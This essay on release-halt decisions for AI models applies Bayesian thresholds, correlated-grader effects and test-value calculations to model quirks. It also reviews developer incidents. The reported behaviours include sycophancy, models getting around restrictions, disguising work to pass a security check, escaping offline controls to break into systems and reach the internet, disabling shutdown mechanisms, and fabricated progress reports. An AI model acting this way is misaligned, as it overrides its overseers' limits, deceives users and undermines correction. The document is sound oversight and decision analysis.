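Suppose a new model that works on spreadsheets sometimes reports that it has checked a total when it hasn't. The developer starts with a 5% probability that this is a serious fault, then updates that probability using Bayes' rule. All the rates in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Serious faults that would produce it | Other quirks that would produce it | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
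|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quirk reappears on independent serving software | 90% | 30% | 3 | 14% |
| It also appears in tasks without spreadsheets | 60% | 15% | 4 | 39% |
| An audit finds no serious fault | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 22% |

The odds are 1/19 × 3 × 4 × 0.44 ≈ 0.28, which is a probability of about 22%. If C is 1, L is 20 and d is 0.8, the threshold is 1/(0.8 × 20) = 6.25%, so the release stops. The expected loss is about 4.3 for releasing the model and 1.9 for halting.

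The clean audit more than halved the odds but didn't change the decision. To bring the probability from 39% to below 6.25%, an audit with the same false-alarm rate would have needed to detect just over 90% of serious faults.

Suppose instead that the quirk is a fondness for goblins, with the same evidence and the same 22%. Even in the worst case anyone could reasonably expect, the habit would mostly annoy people, so L might be 0.5. The threshold would then be 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5, or 250%. No probability can be that high, so the developer should release the model even if it is certain that the habit is real and spreading.

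The goblins could also be a sign of a worse, hidden fault in training. The developer can give that fault its own probability and loss, then add the loss a halt would avert from each problem. If there is a 1% chance of a hidden fault with an L of 20, a halt would avert 0.01 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.16 from that fault and about 0.09 from the goblins. The total of about 0.25 is still well below the halt's cost of 1, but it could justify a cheap test for the hidden fault.

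### When tests share a weakness

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one accounts for the earlier results. The ratio of 4, for example, should compare serious faults with other quirks that have also reappeared on new software. If two tests share a weakness, multiplying their separate ratios overstates the combined evidence.

Suppose the developer used the same automated grader for both of the worrying results. In 10% of the quirks that aren't serious, the grader misreads the model's answers and makes both tests positive. The rest of each test's false positives occur independently. Each test can then still have the rates in the table, but the chance that both are positive for a quirk that isn't serious rises from 0.3 × 0.15 = 4.5% to:

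0.10 + 0.90 × (0.20/0.90) × (0.05/0.90) ≈ 11.1%

A serious fault makes both tests positive 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), so their joint likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 4.9. This lowers the probability of a serious fault after the clean audit from 22% to 10%.

| How the developer treats the evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| All three results are independent | 5.3 | 22% |
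| The two positive tests share the grader's error | 2.1 | 10% |
| Only the larger of the two positive ratios counts | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| Only the smaller one counts | 1.3 | 6.5% |
| The positive tests share the error, and the model recognised the audit, so the clean result counts for nothing | 4.9 | 20% |

All of these are above 6.25%, though one only barely. *Honey authenticity*, an article on forensic reports about honey, calls it conservative to count only one of two strongly correlated findings. For a release decision, counting only one is cautious when the findings are reassuring, but it makes a halt less likely when they are worrying.

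AI graders share errors to a surprising degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect nine independent judges to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

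Choosing more varied judges may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

The same problem can make a set of clean audits too reassuring. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adapts a formula that engineers use for backup systems that fail together:

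chance that k auditors all miss a fault = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Here γ is the chance that a shared weakness makes every auditor miss the fault, and q is each auditor's chance of missing it otherwise. Suppose each auditor misses 40% of serious faults, and half of those misses come from the shared weakness. Then γ is 0.2 and q is 0.25. Two auditors would both miss 25% of serious faults, compared with 16% if their misses were independent, and adding more auditors could not reduce the figure below 20%.

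Findings can also share a weakness if they rest on the same assumption. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher than it would seem to a reader who counted them as ten separate findings.

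### When another week of testing is worth its cost

A further test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Compared with releasing the model, halting it straight away has an expected gain of pdL − C. If the developer instead runs a test and halts only if the test finds a fault, the expected gain before paying for the test is:

s × p × (dL − C) − f × (1 − p) × C

Here s is the test's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate. Suppose a week's investigation would detect 90% of serious faults and raise a false alarm for 10% of other quirks. With a 22% probability that the spreadsheet quirk is a serious fault, halting straight away gains about 2.5 times the cost of a full halt, and testing first gains about 2.9 times that cost. The week is therefore worth up to about 40% of the cost of a full halt. If it costs 20%, the developer should hold the model for a week and then decide.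 A clean result would lower the probability to 3%, and the release could go ahead, while a bad result would raise it to about 71%.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain that there are two limits to when a doctor should order a test. Below the lower limit, even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the upper limit, even a negative result would not justify withholding it. For the week's investigation, these limits are about 0.7% and 37.5% if the test costs nothing, and about 2.2% and 29% if it costs 0.2.

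A second audit as weak as the first would not be worth running for this decision. Even if it were independent and came back clean, the probability would fall only from 22% to 11%, which is still high enough to halt the release.

### Responses short of a halt

So far the developer could only halt the model or release it to everyone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that there are many options in between. Each has its own C and d, and the best response is the one with the largest value of pdL − C. With L still at 20, invented figures for three responses give:

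| Response | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (d) | Gain if p is 22% | Gain if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with extra monitoring | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Restrict access | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Halt | 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

At a probability of 22%, halting is still slightly better than restricting access, but restricting access is better at 10%, the probability with the shared grader error. With these figures, monitoring is best between 1.7% and 3.3%, restricting access between 3.3% and 17.5%, and halting above 17.5%. A good intermediate option can almost triple the threshold for a halt.

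The restriction has to suit the fault, though. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimated the expected harm from cyberattacks under different kinds of access. For the most advanced models in June 2026, only internal use was clearly within the paper's proposed limit. Access for trusted customers could be acceptable if independent audits showed that the safeguards were adequate. But limiting a model to internal use is a poor restriction if the model might tamper with its developer's own code, because staff may give it more access than any customer would.

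### If nobody can estimate the loss

The most obvious objection to the formula is that L is a guess. Nobody could have put a reliable figure on the harm from the flattering GPT-4o update before its release. But a reviewer can often make the decision without one, by working out how large the loss would have to be to justify a halt:

L = C / (dp)

For the spreadsheet quirk, this is about 6 times the cost of the halt at 22%, and about 12 times at 10%. Reviewers who disagree about whether the loss would be 20 or 200 times that cost can still agree that it would be more than 12 times. Lyons passes on similar advice from the physicist Bob Cousins for results that depend mainly on systematic errors. Physicists should calculate how much larger those errors would have to be to bring the result down to 5 sigma, then judge whether errors that large are plausible.

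This approach stops helping when the possible loss is very large. If L is 10,000 times the cost of a halt, the threshold is about one in 8,000, and few tests could bring the probability below that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, where an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. It calculates that a regulator would need 915 clean trials if an unsafe model would do harm in 1% of trials, but 92,097 if it would do so in 0.01%. When faults are this rare and harmful, the developer may do better to reduce L, for example by denying the model access to the systems it could damage.

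### If those who want to ship choose the numbers

A launch team could get the spreadsheet model released by setting L to 5 instead of 20, which would raise the threshold from 6.25% to 25%. The best protection is to have people who aren't responsible for the launch set L and d for each kind of fault before anyone has found a quirk. Anyone who later changes a figure should have to give a written reason. Other staff can then check how much the decision depends on the change.

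The bias remains when people decide without numbers, and it is harder to see. de Rooij and colleagues found that doctors typically said they would treat suspected tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20% to 50%, while calculations put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors feel worse about harming a patient with unnecessary treatment than about letting the disease do harm. The calculations may also have left out real burdens, such as the pressure on clinics. A manager who expects blame for a needless halt may likewise want too much certainty before ordering one.

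*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) favours explicit commitments over judgment when the decision comes. It criticises a developer's policy for making external release subject to review without clearly committing the developer to stop if its safeguards fell short. It says the policy should leave "as little discretion as is reasonably possible".

### If false alarms wear out attention

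A low threshold produces many needless halts. If every quirk that triggered a halt had a 6.25% chance of justifying it, about 15 out of 16 halts would be unnecessary. Staff might then stop taking warnings seriously. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also warns that too many false positives would make careful investigation infeasible.

The developer can include this harm in C. If C rises from 1 to 1.5 because people respond less well to later warnings, the threshold rises to 9.4%. But it is usually better to reduce false alarms with quick checks. Suppose a developer finds 100 quirks a year, of which two are serious. If it halted only for quirks flagged by a check with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, it would halt about 12 times a year instead of 100 and miss a serious fault about once every five years.

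Staff should also know in advance what share of halts will probably prove unnecessary. A run of unnecessary halts is then no reason to ignore the next warning, unless there are many more of them than estimated.

### If some behaviours should always stop a release

For behaviours such as evading oversight, a workable rule that replaces the calculation has to depend on something investigators observe. For example, a developer could commit to halting whenever it confirms that a model disabled a monitor or hid an action from its users. Some people would stop a release at any probability of such behaviour, but taken literally, this would stop every release, because the probability is never zero.

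The formula supports such a rule. If L is 1,000 times the cost of a halt, the threshold is one in 800, and a confirmed case will almost always exceed it. Evading oversight also makes lesser responses less effective, because monitoring averts little of the loss if the model can get around it. And a clean audit is weak evidence about a model that may be hiding its behaviour.

A fixed rule will sometimes stop a model for a harmless reason. For example, when models disabled a shutdown mechanism, the cause turned out to be ambiguity about which instruction had priority. The rule should therefore include a condition for ending the halt, such as evidence that the behaviour stops when investigators correct the supposed misunderstanding without forbidding the action. The developer should also accept some needless halts so that nobody can argue the rule away just before a launch.

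Fixed rules are best for the few behaviours where L is very large and tests are least reliable. For most other quirks, a fixed rule would be too strict or too lenient, so case-by-case estimates are better. NASA's double rating of faults could help decide which quirks deserve a full estimate.

### Why the burden of proof differs from physics

Physicists also set thresholds according to how much harm an error would do. Grosso and colleagues explain that a false discovery is very harmful because other physicists reorganise their theories and experiments around it. Junk and Lyons add that it can damage the credibility of everything else the team publishes. Wrongly ruling out a particle does less harm, since somebody can find it later with more data. Physicists therefore require 5 sigma to announce a particle but only about 1.6 sigma, or 95% confidence, to exclude one.

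Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, traces this reasoning to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. They wrote in 1933 that whether it matters more to avoid false alarms or missed effects depends on the case, and they left the balance to the investigator. The philosopher Richard Rudner extended the argument to ethics in 1953. In a passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, he argued that the strength of evidence needed for a hypothesis depends on how much a mistake would matter.

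Physicists require 5 sigma before announcing a discovery because the announcement is the riskier choice. For a developer, the riskier choice is to release a model on the assumption that nothing is wrong, so requiring 5 sigma before halting would demand the strongest evidence for the safer choice. Given the figures for the spreadsheet quirk, people who want a full release should have to show that the odds against a serious fault are at least 15 to 1.

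The burden of proof can also shift back to those who want a halt. Halting deployment over the goblins would do more harm than the quirk itself, so they should have to show that something worse is causing it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on could do much more harm than postponing its launch, so the threshold for withdrawing it would be higher.

Even a lower sigma threshold would be unsuitable. Lyons gives an example that also applies to counts of bad answers. Suppose a normal model would give 10 bad answers in a test and a model with a serious fault would give 100. If the new model gives 31, the result is 5.3 sigma above normal, but a count of 31 is about 120 million times more probable from the normal model than from the faulty one. Neither explanation fits well, so the developer should look for a third. The sigma figure alone would have suggested that the model had the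 serious fault.

### Matching the response to the quirk

When there is no time for a full estimate, the main features of a quirk suggest where to start:

| What the developer has found | Response it supports |
|---|---|
| The quirk disappears after a repair to the grader or serving software | Rerun the affected tests, then release |
| The quirk is real, but its worst plausible effect is minor and unrelated safety tests show no change | Release, log the quirk and remove its cause in later training |
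| The effect is unknown, and a short test could change the decision | Hold the release until the test is complete |
| The possible harm is moderate and depends on who uses the model or how | Restrict access and monitor use |
| The quirk makes unrelated safety tests worse, or comes back after retraining | Halt until the developer has found the cause and confirmed the correction |
| Investigators have confirmed that the model evaded oversight or concealed a harmful action | Halt under a fixed rule, including internal use |

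## What developers have done when a model behaved oddly

When developers find a quirk, they rarely have good estimates of how likely it is to occur or how much harm it could do. Their decisions show what they relied on instead. Most of the cases below come from OpenAI because it published detailed accounts of them, so they don't show how its models compare with other developers' models.

| Case | What the developer knew | Decision | What followed |
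|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good test results, but some uneasy testers | Release | Withdrawal within days |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Unwanted actions while staff were using it | Pause internal access | Limited access again, with new monitoring |
| OpenAI's newest models, summer 2026 | A break-in at another company, and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Pause some training for two weeks | Another model got online in September |
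| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | A model in training had reached the internet | Pause training and evaluation | Training resumed in October, with stricter rules |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident | Delay training by at least six weeks | Training due to start in January |

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 update. But none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and it had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these subjective impressions, and released it because users in the trial liked it.

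The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged its trials by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update included a new reward based on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval tends to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The formal tests didn't measure flattery, so their good results weren't evidence against it either.

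Both results therefore had likelihood ratios close to 1, and only the testers' unease should have changed the odds much. In the invented example at the start, such unease raised the probability of a serious fault from 2% to about 17%. At 17%, a halt that would prevent 80% of the loss from a fault is worthwhile if that loss is more than about 7 times the harm from halting. That harm was probably small here, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o.

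The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt that night and started the rollback on Monday.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked helpful, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

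The company called the release a mistake and promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to explain known limitations with each update.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Later releases provide only partial evidence. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browsing tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this was the most frequent misaligned behaviour measured in several GPT-5 models. A newer kind of audit would have found it before release. OpenAI could hardly have blocked the launch over a behaviour it had not yet found, so this case is more evidence of a gap in its testing than of a broken promise.

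GPT-5.5 is a better test of the promise. Before deploying the model, OpenAI simulated how it would behave as a programming agent for the company's staff, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it measured. OpenAI still deployed it. That did not necessarily break the promise, which was only to consider such problems as reasons to block a launch. But OpenAI didn't explain in its account of the simulation why the increase in misalignment was acceptable.

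OpenAI stopped several models in 2026, but each time it could point to a specific action or a dangerous capability. In its accounts of these cases, it doesn't describe blocking a public launch because testers felt uneasy. A quietly postponed launch might leave no public record, so outsiders can't verify the most important part of the promise.

### Unwanted actions in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. It once published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only within the company. In another task, it disguised part of its work to get past a security check.

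OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. Many safeguards for AI assistants check one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. After pausing staff access to the model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause the model's work until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them better behaved.

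Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and staff judged the ones they missed to be minor. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so the replay mainly tested known failures. By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since access resumed. It did not give the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate what rate of evasion this rules out.

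Even with access limited to staff, some of the model's actions could not be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but other people had already seen them and used them in their own work. This did no obvious damage because the results were a useful research finding, but confidential data would have spread in the same way.

### The pauses of August and September

The new safeguards for the long-running model covered its use by staff, but some of OpenAI's research tests had weaker monitoring. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline. 日本時事新聞 reports that they broke into some research systems at OpenAI and some systems at Hugging Face, and that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A reviewer who considers only models awaiting launch would have missed that model.

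OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Besides the break-in, OpenAI had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in the company's safety policy.

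OpenAI also introduced a rule for alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though this varies a lot.

On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the run. The August rule called for a much faster stop for alerts of the highest priority, which one would expect to include a model reaching the internet. Either OpenAI gave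 this alert a lower priority or staff missed the deadline. The 35-second cut-off that OpenAI described in November does not solve this problem, because it shortens only the time between an order to stop and the stop.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, says the wider pause came just hours after a disclosure on 25 September that agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. The company expected it would have to pause again as new problems emerged.

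This pause fits the definition of a halt because it had a stated condition. It would last until OpenAI had verified that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers of the network, and the pause ended on 1 October. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI describes using its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found further ways to reach the internet and to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

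### Safety cases and reviews

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's safety case for the September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption but not the second, so the company knew which part of its argument had failed.

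OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September, during the pause. It proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each increase in ability brings new behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. If a model has an unexplained quirk, its safety case could list the explanation staff are assuming and the argument that depends on it.

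On 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews with different tests at each stage. Before a model leaves its isolated environment for general use by staff, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying recorded programming sessions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines the alerts from internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

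The company also investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, which should help prevent the normalization of deviance that preceded both shuttle accidents. But 日本時事新聞's account describes no separate standard for behaviour that nobody can explain. A reviewer still has to decide whether such behaviour makes the evidence for a model inadequate.

### A delay without an incident

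Lotz reported on 30 November that Anthropic had decided to delay its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The decision did not follow an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

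A delay of this kind avoids arguments about what an incident meant, and staff have no particular failure to play down. But it is harder to know when the work is finished. OpenAI could test whether it had closed the gap in its network, whereas Anthropic has to decide whether its standard is high enough and how to measure it. The published minimum of six weeks is not a condition for resuming.

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later concluded that Claude's break-ins at outside organisations involved misalignment, which makes that argument less convincing. A developer that has not paused may have safer models or may have judged similar incidents more leniently.

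Some critics consider the delay far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. That disagreement is about the pace of the whole field, and a reviewer would still have to decide what to do about a particular quirk even if it were settled.

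### Behaviour below the defined danger levels

Developers' safety policies mostly concern what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A model could flatter users or invent progress reports without coming near either level. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject them. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would be revised.

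The policies METR compared in 2025, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, usually tie a halt to dangerous capabilities. METR stresses that the policies differ, and companies revise them, so either company's policy may now cover more than that. Where a policy does not mention unexplained behaviour, the people reviewing the launch must use their own judgment.

That judgment can go wrong even when staff have test results. No capability threshold would have prevented Anthropic from releasing the version of Claude Mythos 5 that had done slightly worse on alignment tests. A rule could instead have required the team to explain the gap or repeat the tests until they could distinguish it from chance.

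Outside evaluators may notice quirks that a policy doesn't cover. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. This access makes it easier for them to find and report problems, but doesn't by itself let them stop a release.

### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI tries to predict how often users will see a behaviour by simulating conversations. Staff take recent conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count known kinds of bad behaviour and search for new ones. After release, staff can repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the prediction.

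The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using only those from users who had allowed it and removing identifying details first. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the release. It made predictions for earlier models in retrospect, which is a weaker test because staff may already have known what had gone wrong.

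Across the models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the method predicts 10 cases in 100,000 messages, the true number would typically be about 7 or 15. In a product with ten million messages a day, that is between about 670 and 1,500 cases a day. This is often precise enough to decide whether to release the model, since the harm from each case is usually much less certain. But half of the predictions were further off, and the worst errors can be about ten times larger.

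The simulation was most useful when a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. In these cases, it predicted the change better than OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts or an assumption that the rate would stay the same. It also largely avoided evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of some traditional tests.

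To find out where the errors came from, OpenAI simulated a model that was already in use and compared its simulated behavior with its real behavior. The model was the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for a large share of the error, especially in the worst predictions. Changes in what users asked accounted for part of the rest.

For programming agents, OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools and files that the agent would have used. A judge asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a less well-equipped simulator, the figure was 11.6%.

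The method's main limitation is that it cannot measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, such a behaviour could still occur up to 50 times daily. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

The conversations also come from people using an older model, and people will give the new model different work if it can do more. The method would probably have missed some of the long-running model's behaviour, because earlier models gave up before reaching the situations in which it misbehaved. OpenAI currently simulates only one reply at a time, so it may also miss problems that build up over a long conversation. Some of its graders rely on the model's reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

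Outside auditors rarely have access to users' private conversations with a developer's models. When OpenAI tried deployment simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That would still be accurate enough to detect a large increase in a common behaviour. On 3 December 2026, OpenAI listed deployment simulation among the ways it currently measures alignment.

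### Finding faults in users' reactions

Developers use simulation to find problems before release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find, after release, the problems that testing missed. AI judges search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then consider whether the model's behavior was responsible. They group similar cases to reveal patterns nobody had thought to test for.

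In one case, ChatGPT kept promising to finish a task in the background, which it could not do, and made up progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet command that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear when the user complained about losing data, and would have been hard to recognise from the code alone.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but it is weak evidence about any one conversation. If 1% of conversations normally contain a violation, about 2% of those with a worsening mood would, and the other 98% would be false leads. The judges still have to examine what the model did.

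Sheahan tested the judges on conversations with more bad behaviour than occurs in normal use. More capable judges found more of the real problems without raising too many false alarms, and their severity ratings were closer to human experts'. The judges also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o, which had drawn complaints. These results don't measure what share of unknown faults the method finds in ordinary use.

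A search for unhappy users can easily miss flattery, because people often enjoy it. Users in the GPT-4o trial liked the update, so such a search might have missed many of the worst conversations. Simulating conversations and testing them for sycophancy would have been more likely to reveal the problem. User reactions are also little help when an agent works for hours without a user watching. And because this method only works after people have used the model, it can shorten the time that a fault does harm but cannot prevent the first cases.

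### What to record when a quirk remains open

A developer that ships a model with an unexplained quirk should record enough for someone else to tell later whether the decision still holds. Take the spreadsheet model that sometimes reports checking a total when it hasn't. Suppose a further week's investigation finds no serious fault and the developer releases it. With invented figures, the record might look like this:

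| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rate observed | 12 false reports in 4,000 tasks, or 0.3% (95% confidence interval 0.16% to 0.52%) |
| Conditions | Model version, system prompt, serving software, grader, and type and length of task |
| Explanation assumed | The model treats a check as still valid after someone has edited the sheet |
| Evidence for it | Fewer false reports in tasks without edits, but no test by retraining |
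| What would contradict it | A false report in a task with no edits |
| What would reopen the case | A rate of 1% or more, longer tasks, or permission to make payments |
| Responsibility | A named person outside the launch team, and a date for the next review |

Staff should record the number of trials and the conditions along with the rate, or nobody will know whether it has changed. Suppose they check 2,000 similar tasks each week with the same grader. At a rate of 0.3%, they would expect about 6 false reports. The case would reopen at 20, a number that chance would almost never produce, while a real increase to 2% would produce about 40. If staff change the grader, they should run both versions on the same tasks before comparing the new rate with the old one.

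The record should also label the explanation as an assumption. After a few months, people can easily come to accept "caused by edits to the sheet" as fact, even if nobody has tested it. Writing down in advance what would contradict the explanation makes it harder to stretch it to fit new cases, the way astronomers stretched the Vulcan hypothesis.

A change in how people use a model can matter as much as a change in the model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery that is merely annoying when someone asks about a recipe could harm someone in a mental health crisis. New tools, longer sessions and wider access should also lead developers to reassess a quirk, even if its measured rate hasn't changed.

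The record should list any other models that share the suspected cause, including those still in training. OpenAI's goblin quirk reappeared in a model that had started training before anyone found the source. The developer needs to measure each of those models separately before release. It can then check the open cases at every safety review, while it can still keep the model at its current stage.
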